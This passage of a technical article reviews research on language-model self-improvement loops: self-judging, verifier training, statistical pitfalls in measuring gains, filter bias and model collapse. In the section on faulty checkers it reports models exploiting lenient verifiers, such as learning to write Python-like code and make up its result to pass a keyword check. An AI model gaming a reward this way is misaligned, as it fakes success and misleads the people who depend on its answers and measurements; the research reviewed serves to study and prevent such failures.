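| 2 | 80% | 20% | 65% | 6.7 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 69% | 4.4 | 92.3% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 72% | 2.6 | 86.4% |

Overall accuracy levels off near 75%, although the model judges answers as well in the last round as in the first. Gains shrink because the answers to each question become uniform, which leaves less to choose between. Pass@10 eventually falls to 75% too, closing its gap with overall accuracy.

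Song and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by changing the judge. Pass@k no longer declined for large k when they filtered with the known answers, but it still declined when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion one, since even a stronger judge accepts wrong answers to some questions. The results of judging by the probability of "Correct" also fit this explanation. This method pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100% in a single round, and the gap immediately disappeared.

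Known answers can also show how much a saturated model still has to learn. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* tested this with puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B judged each of its solutions several times and was then trained to favour those it had confidently accepted over those it had confidently rejected. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three rounds, gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The later rounds' figures are for the best of several confidence cut-offs, and accuracy fell with other cut-offs.

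But when the researchers used known answers in the second round instead, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 53.2%. Evidently, the model could still learn a lot from its own solutions, and the poor quality of its judgements limited its improvement. The relative difference was greatest on the hardest puzzles, with six to eight islanders, where accuracy reached 20.3% after a second self-judged round and 30.2% after a round with known answers.

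### The solver-verifier model

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the slowdown with differential equations that track two quantities during training. The solver's uncertainty, S, is the average negative log-probability of an answer the model samples at random. The verifier's uncertainty, V, is the same measure for the answer the model selects from 16 samples, using its own judgements and the answers' probabilities. Lower values mean the model is more confident.

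The difference G = S − V drives the improvement, much as a height difference drives the flow of water:

dS/dt = −α(kG − b)

dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time in epochs, and α, β, k and b are constants. The solver improves faster than the verifier (α is larger than β), so the difference between them shrinks. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

The solution, with G₀ for the initial difference, is an exponential decay:

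G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α − β)t)

Each epoch removes the same fraction of what remains above the final value b/k. For one small Llama-type model, Sun and colleagues estimated a decay rate of 0.244 per epoch. This removes 22% of the remainder each time, so half of it is gone in about three epochs. The solver's uncertainty approaches the limit

S(∞) = S₀ − [α / (α − β)] · (G₀ − b/k)

where S₀ is its starting value.

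Sun and colleagues chose a simple form for the equations rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. They assumed that the constants stay the same throughout training, then checked the result against data. They trained four small Phi and Llama models for ten epochs, mainly on mathematics problems, and the exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainties well. For Phi-4-mini, R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) was above 0.9. This gives the theory only limited support, because an exponential curve with adjustable constants can fit almost any quantity that falls quickly and then levels off. The curves were also fitted to all ten epochs. Testing the theory as a forecast would require fitting only the first few epochs and then predicting the rest.

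The formula for the limit has a strange implication. Suppose S₀ = 60, V₀ = 40, b/k = 4 and α is twice β. The solver's uncertainty then falls to 28. If a better verifier starts at 35 instead of 40, the solver reaches 18, which makes sense. But if the verifier stays at 40 and the solver starts at 70, which is worse, it also reaches 18. According to the equations, a less confident model with the same verifier ends up more confident, because the larger initial difference drives both quantities further down. (The paper gives two different formulas for the effect of a larger initial difference, one in the main text and one in the appendix. Each is correct for one of these two cases.)

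A more basic problem is that the theory describes the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose steadily as uncertainty fell, with correlations of around −0.9 or stronger, but there was hardly any correlation for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. Under one judging method, the accuracy of both Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini on MATH started to fall after several epochs while the models kept getting more confident. Sun and colleagues think that wrong answers with low uncertainty misled the training. The same thing happens in sharpening when the most probable answer is wrong, and a curve of the model's uncertainty does not show it.

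Still, the equations capture the main feature of these experiments, that self-training uses up the difference that drives it. They also suggest that better judgements from outside would change the limit. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. With these answers, accuracy on the MATH training problems after ten epochs was 46.2% rather than 45.1% for Phi-4-mini, and 52.5% rather than 49.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. Outside answers made no useful difference on GSM8K, where the small models' accuracy after self-training was already close to DeepSeek-V3's.

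The theory also predicts that the timing of the outside answers hardly matters. Sun and colleagues consider this confirmed, but Llama-3.2-3B reached 53.5% on MATH when all the outside answers were added in the first epoch and 51.3% when they were added in the eighth. That 2.2-point difference is about two thirds of the average benefit of using outside answers.

### Whether a better verifier can move the limit

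Some improvements need no outside information. Song and colleagues found that a model's different ways of judging its own answers often disagree, so an answer that passes two tests is more likely to be right than one that passes only one. When Qwen-1.5 7B filtered its answers to GSM8K problems, the accuracy of those it kept rose by 7.5 points using the probability it assigned to "Correct", 4.0 using its written verdicts, and 9.0 when an answer had to pass both tests.

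Letting the model revise its answers can help too. On the islander puzzles, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model judged its solution, tried again if it found a mistake, and trained on pairs of rejected and accepted attempts. It reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with known answers. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% with this method, so the method seems to depend on a capable starting model. Revising answers also takes much more computing than judging each solution once.

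Another approach, used in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to verify its own solutions. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average accuracy on six tests from 20.2% to 22.7%, a larger gain than training on solutions alone produced.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, went further and trained a model to write useful criticism. Known answers can teach a verifier to say whether a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is. Their method relies on the fact that a model finds mistakes more easily when it has a correct solution to compare with:

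1. The generator attempts a problem.
2. A copy of the verifier sees both the attempt and a reference solution, which lets it give better-informed feedback.
3. The verifier being trained sees only the attempt and writes its own feedback. Training moves its token probabilities towards those of the informed copy, and also rewards it for correct verdicts.
4. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions. It criticises each attempt, and the generator revises it up to 20 times.

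The tests used competition problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts. On the easier problems, it reached 27.4% accuracy after 20 revisions with the trained verifier, and 20.6% when the untrained model criticised itself. On the harder problems, which it had never solved in 32 attempts, it reached 5.5% with the trained verifier, about twice the result with the untrained one. On the hardest questions of a science test, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0%. Before training, the verifier's scores had kept rising with each revision while accuracy did not improve.

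These gains come from extra computation at test time, and the generator has not changed. Wu and Raghunathan therefore trained the generator to revise its answers using the verifier's feedback, rewarding it whenever the final answer was correct. They started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The accuracy of its first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder ones. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

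So the plateau was not a fixed limit of the model. But the trained verifier contributed little to the better first attempts. The generator's first-attempt accuracy across all problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when it relied on its own untrained feedback during training, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. Most of the gain therefore came from practising revision. The verifier mattered more after 20 revisions, when accuracy was 39.4% without it and 43.3% with it.

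Both versions used outside information, because the reward always depended on known answers. The trained verifier had also learned from reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that better verifiers and better generators could improve each other over many rounds, but they trained the generator this way only once.

### Measuring gains against a model that did not train

Later rounds often add only a point or two, and chance can easily produce differences of that size. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of these chance differences by running a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B through the same tests as the trained models. Because the frozen copy was not trained between tests, any gain it showed must be measurement error.

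Xu and colleagues examined claims that self-training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach. A common rule counts a problem as newly solved if the original model failed in every sample and the trained model succeeded at least once. They applied this rule to two evaluations of the same frozen model on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with 128 samples per problem. The model failed every sample on 25 problems in the first evaluation, then solved seven of them in the second. The rule therefore counted 28% of the unsolved problems as newly solved, even though the model had not changed.

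Rare successes explain this. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of its attempts, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts. Requiring two successes excludes all seven problems, since each had only one, but this stricter rule still gave a false rate of 5.8% across all 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model. One self-trained model scored 4.8% by the same rule, which is no evidence of a gain.

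Xu and colleagues instead combined 11 evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 samples per problem. They then tested whether each problem's success rate had risen after training by more than chance would explain, adjusting for the number of problems. When they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model, they found no gains.

They then compared several ways of choosing training data over three rounds, using the same training problems and fine-tuning on similar numbers of solutions. The last column shows gains on the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

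| How the training data was chosen | Change in accuracy, in points | Problems improved, out of 60 | Rarely solved problems improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the model's own answers, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions that match the known answer (STaR) | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 12 | 1 |
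| Solutions by a stronger model, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |

Some gains from self-training remain under the stricter test. Most are on problems the model could already solve fairly often, as the theory of sharpening predicts. Only training on the stronger model's solutions brought substantial gains on rarely solved problems, and a statistical analysis showed that the larger overall benefit of those solutions did not fully explain this. The known answers in STaR made little difference on these problems because they can only confirm solutions the model has already found.

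The evidence is inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Training on the stronger model's solutions led to gains on five of them and self-training to gains on two, a difference that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also studied only one model family and trained for only about 270 steps, using a form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters, so longer training might do more.

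The three majority-vote runs differed only in their random seeds, yet their accuracy changes ranged from −1.5 to +3.3 points. Differences between later rounds are often no larger than this spread.

The losses were much clearer than the gains on unsolved problems. Xu and colleagues took 1,163 MATH problems of medium difficulty for the model and counted those it solved in at least half of its attempts before training but clearly less than half afterwards. They found 88 such problems with majority voting and 106 with STaR, compared with about eight without training. STaR's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the same run.

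## How faulty selection amplifies errors

A filter that favours wrong outputs amplifies errors, because each round trains the model to produce more of the wrong outputs that the filter accepts. Losses like those Xu and colleagues measured can then grow from round to round.

Suppose half of a model's solutions use good reasoning and half use bad reasoning, and a filter accepts 40% of the good solutions and 80% of the bad ones. If the model is retrained on the accepted solutions each round, the odds of good reasoning halve each round.

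| Rounds completed | Odds, good to bad | Share of good reasoning | Solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 11% | 76% |

The loop converges to a model that uses only bad reasoning, yet the acceptance rate still rises, as with the filter for neat layout. A much smaller bias has the same effect more slowly. If the filter accepts bad reasoning only 5% more often than good reasoning, the share of good reasoning falls below a third after 15 rounds.

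### Where the bias comes from

An answer checker tests only the final answer, so it accepts solutions that are correct by luck. In an example from Zhang (2026), *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, a solution computes 9 × 5 as 50 but still ends with the right answer, 45. Bad reasoning usually reaches the right answer less often than good reasoning, so accepting some lucky solutions does not by itself bias the filter towards bad reasoning. The filter becomes biased when a shortcut passes the check more reliably than sound reasoning does. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a logic benchmark on which models should work out a general rule. The checker tests only the predicted labels, and one trained model listed labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

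When a model writes a rationale after seeing the correct answer, as in STaR, the rationale passes the answer check whether its reasoning is good or bad. If justifying a known answer produces bad reasoning more often than solving the problem would, the training data gets worse even though the filter accepts good and bad reasoning at the same rate.

Majority voting can classify most answers correctly at first, even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose that out of 100 answers, eight share the same mistake, two are right, and the other 90 are wrong in different ways. Voting accepts the eight and rejects the rest, including the two right answers, so it classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. But training on the accepted answers makes the shared mistake more common, so voting becomes less accurate.

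Both stages appear in the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review. In one experiment, 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the verdicts were right. In a longer run from another study, the share of right verdicts fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the reward for agreeing with the majority kept rising.

A model that judges its own outputs may also favour its own style. Sharpening by log-probability always has this effect. If the model writes 60% of its solutions in one style and 40% in another, and each round of selection squares the odds, the first style's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not solutions in that style are more accurate.

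Separate judges can have a similar weakness. One study in the survey trained a model against a judge that scores each step of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so wording accounted for much of what the model had learned. Adding judges may help less than expected, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

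### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Zhang tested whether a stricter filter could stop errors from building up. The method, Verified Self-Improvement, keeps a solution only if it passes four checks:

- The final answer is right.
- At least 80% of the arithmetic expressions that the software can read are correct.
- No named quantity changes by more than half between distant steps without an update in between.
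- Quantities make sense, so that, for instance, the number of people is a whole number and not negative.

The experiment ran for five rounds. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model, wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, and training continued from the previous round's model. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test problems. The last row adds DPO, which trains on pairs of outputs. Here, DPO trained the model to prefer solutions that passed every check to ones that had the right answer but failed a check on their reasoning.

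| Solutions kept for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Majority answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| All four checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| All four checks, with DPO | 80.5% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 91.2% |

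After one round, the stricter filter scored slightly below the answer check, but after five rounds it was more than five points ahead. This is what we would expect if flawed solutions do little harm at first and then accumulate. The final difference is also larger than the one- or two-point variation Zhang found when repeating the same evaluation. On the 500-problem subset of MATH, which was not used in training, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with all four checks and to 46.2% with the answer check.

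It is less clear that the improvement comes from removing lucky guesses. About a third of the solutions with right answers failed at least one of the other checks, and Zhang describes these as "exactly the lucky guesses". But a solution passes with one wrong calculation out of five, and so do the roughly 22% of right-answer solutions in which the software found no arithmetic to check. A solution with good reasoning can also fail the third check, because a model that abandons one approach and tries another may use the same name for two different quantities.

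The three reasoning checks passed 84%, 87% and 92% of the right-answer solutions, and 66% passed all three, close to the 67% expected if the failures were unrelated. Careless solutions should often fail several checks at once, so the lack of overlap beyond chance may mean that many failures come from how the software parses the text.

The answer check also kept about 47,000 solutions in the first round, compared with 31,000 for the stricter filter. Each round of training made one pass over all the solutions kept, so the answer-check model trained for about 50% longer in that round and may have overfitted more. Training on a random 31,000 of the right-answer solutions would have separated the effect of longer training from that of the looser filter.

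Majority voting finished within a point of the answer check, although it used no known answers. False consensus did little damage here, presumably because a model that already solves 80% of the problems rarely gives the same wrong answer often enough to win the vote.

### Training a verifier against false consensus

The majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the MATH training problems without using the known answers. They compared their method with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which rewards agreement with the majority answer. Both methods made two passes over the problems and updated the model continuously, so there were no separate rounds.

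CoVerRL uses one model as both generator and verifier:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model judges up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. The problem stays in training only if more than half of the verdicts are positive.
3. Training rewards solutions that match the label. It also rewards the verifier for accepting the majority answer and rejecting the least common one, with equal numbers of each.
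4. After a negative verdict, the model revises the solution, and training rewards revisions that reach the label.

The verifier therefore learns from labels that are sometimes wrong. This can work if most majority answers are right, because the verifier can learn what errors look like on those problems and recognise them on others. But it cannot be expected to catch a mistake the model makes consistently across many problems.

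When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, and only about 70% of the labels were correct. With CoVerRL, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. The label figures are not quite comparable, because CoVerRL drops doubtful problems and TTRL keeps them. Test accuracy does not have this problem, and the next table gives its average over three mathematics tests and one science test.

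| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

The two methods also differed in how far a single update could raise a probability, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Removing parts of the method gives a better idea of the filter's contribution. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the first-attempt average fell from 36.9% to 34.6% without the filter. It fell to 33.4%, about the same as TTRL, when the verifier was not trained, so an untrained verifier gave no real protection against false consensus.

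Even late in training, the verifier rejected only about half of the wrong solutions it judged, along with about 5% of the right ones. When Pan and colleagues trained a verifier on majority-vote labels using an earlier method that did not balance positive and negative examples, it ended up rejecting nearly everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero.

### What a curated loop converges to

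Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the ones that users choose can end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much the curators like it. The curators choose one of K outputs with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), and the next model trains on the chosen outputs.

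When K is large, one round changes the model's probabilities to

new p(x) = old p(x) · e^r(x) / average of e^r

This is the reward-weighted update from the two-route model, with e^r in place of the success rate. After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to its original probability times e^(t · r(x)). If one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows about 150-fold in 50 rounds.

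With repeated retraining, the model converges to producing only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as at the start. The proof assumes that the curators' preferences never change, that retraining reproduces the chosen outputs exactly, and that the original model already produces some outputs with the highest reward. It does not assume that the curators are right, so if they prefer confident mistakes to cautious correct answers, the model converges to producing confident mistakes.

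Selection can also favour some outputs unintentionally. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, then retrained it for ten rounds on images selected by an automatic classifier's confidence. The reward did not explicitly depend on the kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the mix of generated images became increasingly uneven.

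Real data can limit this. When two thirds of the training data in each round was real, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The corresponding theorem limits how far the model can move from the real data only if generated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, which is less than a quarter with a choice of four images.

However, staying close to the real data does not remove the bias. In the example of good and bad reasoning, if half of each round's training data is a fresh sample of the original mixture, which has 50% good reasoning, the share of good reasoning falls to 42%, 38% and 37% over the first three rounds and settles at 36% instead of zero. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) concludes that a limited amount of real data does not defend against curators who deliberately choose bad images.

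Curators can also change their preferences as they get used to the model's outputs. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, found that the loop then has several possible end states, each dominated by a single output, and a small initial advantage can determine which one the loop reaches. With enough reference data in every round, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point.

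### Gains that later reverse

Many filters accept or reject outputs rather than rank them as curators do. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies such a filter in linear regression, which estimates the coefficients that relate inputs to an outcome. The filter, called a verifier, has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a generated data point if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

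In the first round, filtering can improve a model that had little real data to learn from. It removes points that deviate widely, which reduces random error, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. The model improves if the first effect is stronger. Over many rounds, the pull wins:

average squared distance to the verifier's estimate ≤ ρ^(2k) · initial value + sampling error

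Here k is the number of rounds and ρ is a constant below one. The sampling error disappears if the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter filter makes the loop converge faster but does not change the point it converges to.

Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5 and the model starts at 9. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 9.75, 10.13, 10.31 and 10.41. Its error falls from 1 to 0.25 and 0.13, then rises to 0.31 and 0.41, and approaches 0.5 with further rounds. Someone who stopped after two rounds would conclude that the verifier worked. If the model had started at 12, it would have approached 10.5 from above and its error would have fallen throughout. Steady improvement therefore does not show that the verifier is unbiased.

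The proof assumes that the verifier's estimate stays fixed, that the true coefficients lie within its tolerance, and that the generated inputs follow a particular design. Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on models that do not meet these conditions. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a second network rated most realistic. Its image-quality score, where lower is better, reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had also learned from 60,000 real images, so the loop passed on information from far more data than the generator had seen. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or the images got worse.

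They also retrained a 135-million-parameter language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, while training without a filter brought no real gain. The abstract's claim that an external verifier will prevent model collapse goes further than these results, and a strongly biased verifier can cause collapse as the paper defines it.

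### How weak a useful filter can be

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) has a more optimistic theorem, but it concerns weak data rather than weak filters. In the loop it analyses, the model attempts every problem several times, and a filter keeps only correct responses. An outside source then supplies responses to the problems the model failed, and these enter the training data unfiltered. If at least a fraction β of the outside responses are correct in every round, the model converges to answering every training problem correctly.

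With β = 10%, one setting of the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy with high probability after 58 rounds, using about 170 attempts per problem for 7,000 problems. The guarantee holds because a correct response, once found, keeps passing the filter in later rounds, while wrong ones are rejected. It requires a filter that never makes a mistake, a model that fits its training data perfectly, and an outside source whose success rate does not fall as the remaining problems get harder.

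Amin and colleagues tested the method for five rounds with Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K. Test accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.3% without a filter and rose to 37.1% with a filter that used known answers. Adding outside responses raised it to 44.6%, or 43.8% when half of them were wrong. The outside responses made little difference to test results on a set of programming problems.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, did allow the filter to make mistakes. Their theorem covers a single round of training a simple classifier with two possible labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the filter keeps a right label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

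p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if p is above it. The threshold is the point at which right and wrong labels are equally common among those the filter keeps. If the filter keeps 80% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones, up to two thirds of the generated labels can be wrong. If it has the opposite bias, training succeeds only when fewer than a third are wrong.

A more capable model does not always make a better filter. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, Feng and colleagues got better results when Llama-2 selected the training data than when the stronger Llama-3 did.

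### When beating chance is enough

An imperfect filter might still be good enough if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, proved a version of this for reinforcement learning. With a and b again for the shares of right and wrong answers that the checker accepts, the result depends on

J = a − b

When J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, and the checker's mistakes only slow the rise. When J is zero, accuracy does not improve consistently, and when J is negative, it falls to zero. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems, in which the researchers randomly flipped some verdicts, showed the same boundary.

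Filtering and retraining has the same dividing line, a = b, because each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b. But its speed depends on this ratio rather than on the difference J = a − b, so wrongly accepted answers do more harm than wrongly rejected ones. A filter that accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones quadruples the odds in each round. One that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has the same J, 0.3, but raises the odds by only half.

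The theorem assumes that the filter is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose that 50% of a model's outputs are right, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but use a trick that makes the filter always accept them. The filter accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the ordinary wrong ones. J starts at 0.78, which looks excellent.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 37 | 60 |
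|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 97% | 95% | 86% | 50% | 8% |

By the third round, the ordinary mistakes have almost disappeared and nearly all the remaining wrong answers use the trick. The filter now accepts 96% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, so J is now negative even though the filter hasn't changed. Developers who rely on J would have to keep measuring it on the current model's outputs.

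*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this with real models by planting faults in a checker for arithmetic problems. Random mistakes delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models soon exploited this and stopped improving. When it accepted every output containing the word "python", they learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's result. According to figures in Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a sound checker but fell to 0.6% with this one. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, since a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly.

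Many real faults are harmless because the model cannot easily exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that are naturally too lenient and found no growth in wrongly accepted programs during training for any of three model families. But verdicts that are better than chance are not always enough in practice, even when the mistakes are random. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of the questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another, models trained with judges at most 81% accurate ended up worse than they started, while those trained with judges at least 92% accurate improved.

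## How unselected self-generated data narrows a model

Repeated self-training can also narrow a model when there is no filter and each new model learns to imitate the last one. Selection narrows a model by favouring some outputs over others, as the falling pass@k showed. Without a filter, the narrowing comes from small imitation errors that carry over into the next round's data.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses rare content, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less. They name three sources of error:

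- Finite samples: a rare item may be missing from the generated data, and the next model then cannot learn it.
- Limited models: a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters puts its centre between them, however much data there is.
- Imperfect training: the training procedure may favour some patterns even when the data is plentiful and the network could represent it exactly.

If the other two errors are absent, a model's limited ability to represent the data causes error only in the first generation, because later models of the same type can copy the first model's bell curve perfectly. Finite samples cause new losses in every round.

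### A phrasing used 10% of the time

Suppose a model chooses between two phrasings and uses the rarer one 10% of the time. In each round it writes 20 samples, and the next model reproduces their frequencies exactly, so the finite sample size is the only source of error. The chance that none of the 20 samples contains the rarer phrasing is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If that happens, no later model will use it. If it appears three times, its share rises to 15%, and the next round samples at that rate.

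Rises and falls in the rarer phrasing's share balance out on average, so its expected share stays at 10%, but diversity shrinks. Diversity can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the rarer phrasing's share. This is half the chance that two random samples differ. Each round multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/20, so after 20 rounds it has fallen to 36% of its starting value. Eventually only one phrasing survives, and it is the rarer one in 10% of runs. The average share across many runs would therefore still be 10%, even though every run had lost one of the phrasings. Shumailov and colleagues give the general rule that an item with share q is eventually lost with probability 1 − q.

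They prove a similar result for a bell curve refitted each round to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve. The estimated variance is correct on average, but in any single run it shrinks to zero.

Larger samples greatly slow the loss of diversity. With 2,000 samples per round, 20 rounds reduce the expected diversity by only 1%. But a phrasing that appears in 1 of every 2,000 outputs on average still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, so a larger sample mainly shifts the early losses to rarer content.

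The sampling method can do more harm than the number of samples. Suppose the two phrasings differ in a single token and the temperature is 0.8. The rarer phrasing then makes up 6.0% of the first round's text instead of 10%, and the temperature alone would reduce it to 3.1% in the second round. Many developers also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability, often 95%. In the second round the common phrasing reaches 96.9% by itself, so the software never picks the rarer one, no matter how many samples it draws.

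### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the articles, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation of the model on the output. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. Training on generated text without any of the original data worsened this by 20 to 28 points. In one example, a later generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

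Performance dropped only slightly in the runs that kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. These runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference. All the runs used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This favours common text even more strongly than a low temperature does, so the experiment probably exaggerates how quickly ordinary sampling would narrow a model.

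The outputs became more uniform, with later generations producing more text that was very probable under the first model. But later generations also produced more text that the first model would never have produced. This text consists of accumulated errors, which a measure of diversity alone could count as variety.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues studied similar loops in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023; "MAD" stands for model autophagy disorder). They measured image quality and variety separately and found that one or the other declined unless each generation of models was trained on enough fresh real images. Reusing a fixed set of real images delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Training on only the best-looking generated images preserved quality but made variety fall faster.

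### Replacing, keeping and adding real data

Both studies helped start a dispute about how much real data a loop needs. The phrasing example can show why the answers differ. Under replacement, as above, each round's 20 samples replace the old ones. Accumulation starts with 20 real examples and adds 20 generated ones each round, discarding nothing. A third option replaces the data each round but takes 10% of it, two examples on average, from fresh real text.

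The table gives expected values. The error is the squared difference between the phrasing's share and the true 10%.

| Training data | Diversity left after 20 rounds | Diversity left after 100 rounds | Error after 100 rounds, compared with the first round | Error after 100 rounds, compared with equally many real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 36% | 0.6% | 20 times | 20 times |
| Replacement with 10% fresh real text | 78% | 78% | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
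| Accumulation | 92% | 92% | 1.6 times | 160 times |

Accumulation preserves diversity because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so it cannot change the share of each phrasing much, and the effects of all later batches add up to a finite limit. But accumulation cannot bring back a phrasing that the first 20 real examples missed, whereas fresh real text can. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally considered irreversible, but in this example that is true only while no fresh real text enters the loop.

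The two error columns support opposite conclusions about accumulation. The model is hardly worse after 100 rounds than after the first, which suggests that accumulation is safe. But by then it has trained on 2,000 examples, and its error is 160 times what it would have been with 2,000 real ones.

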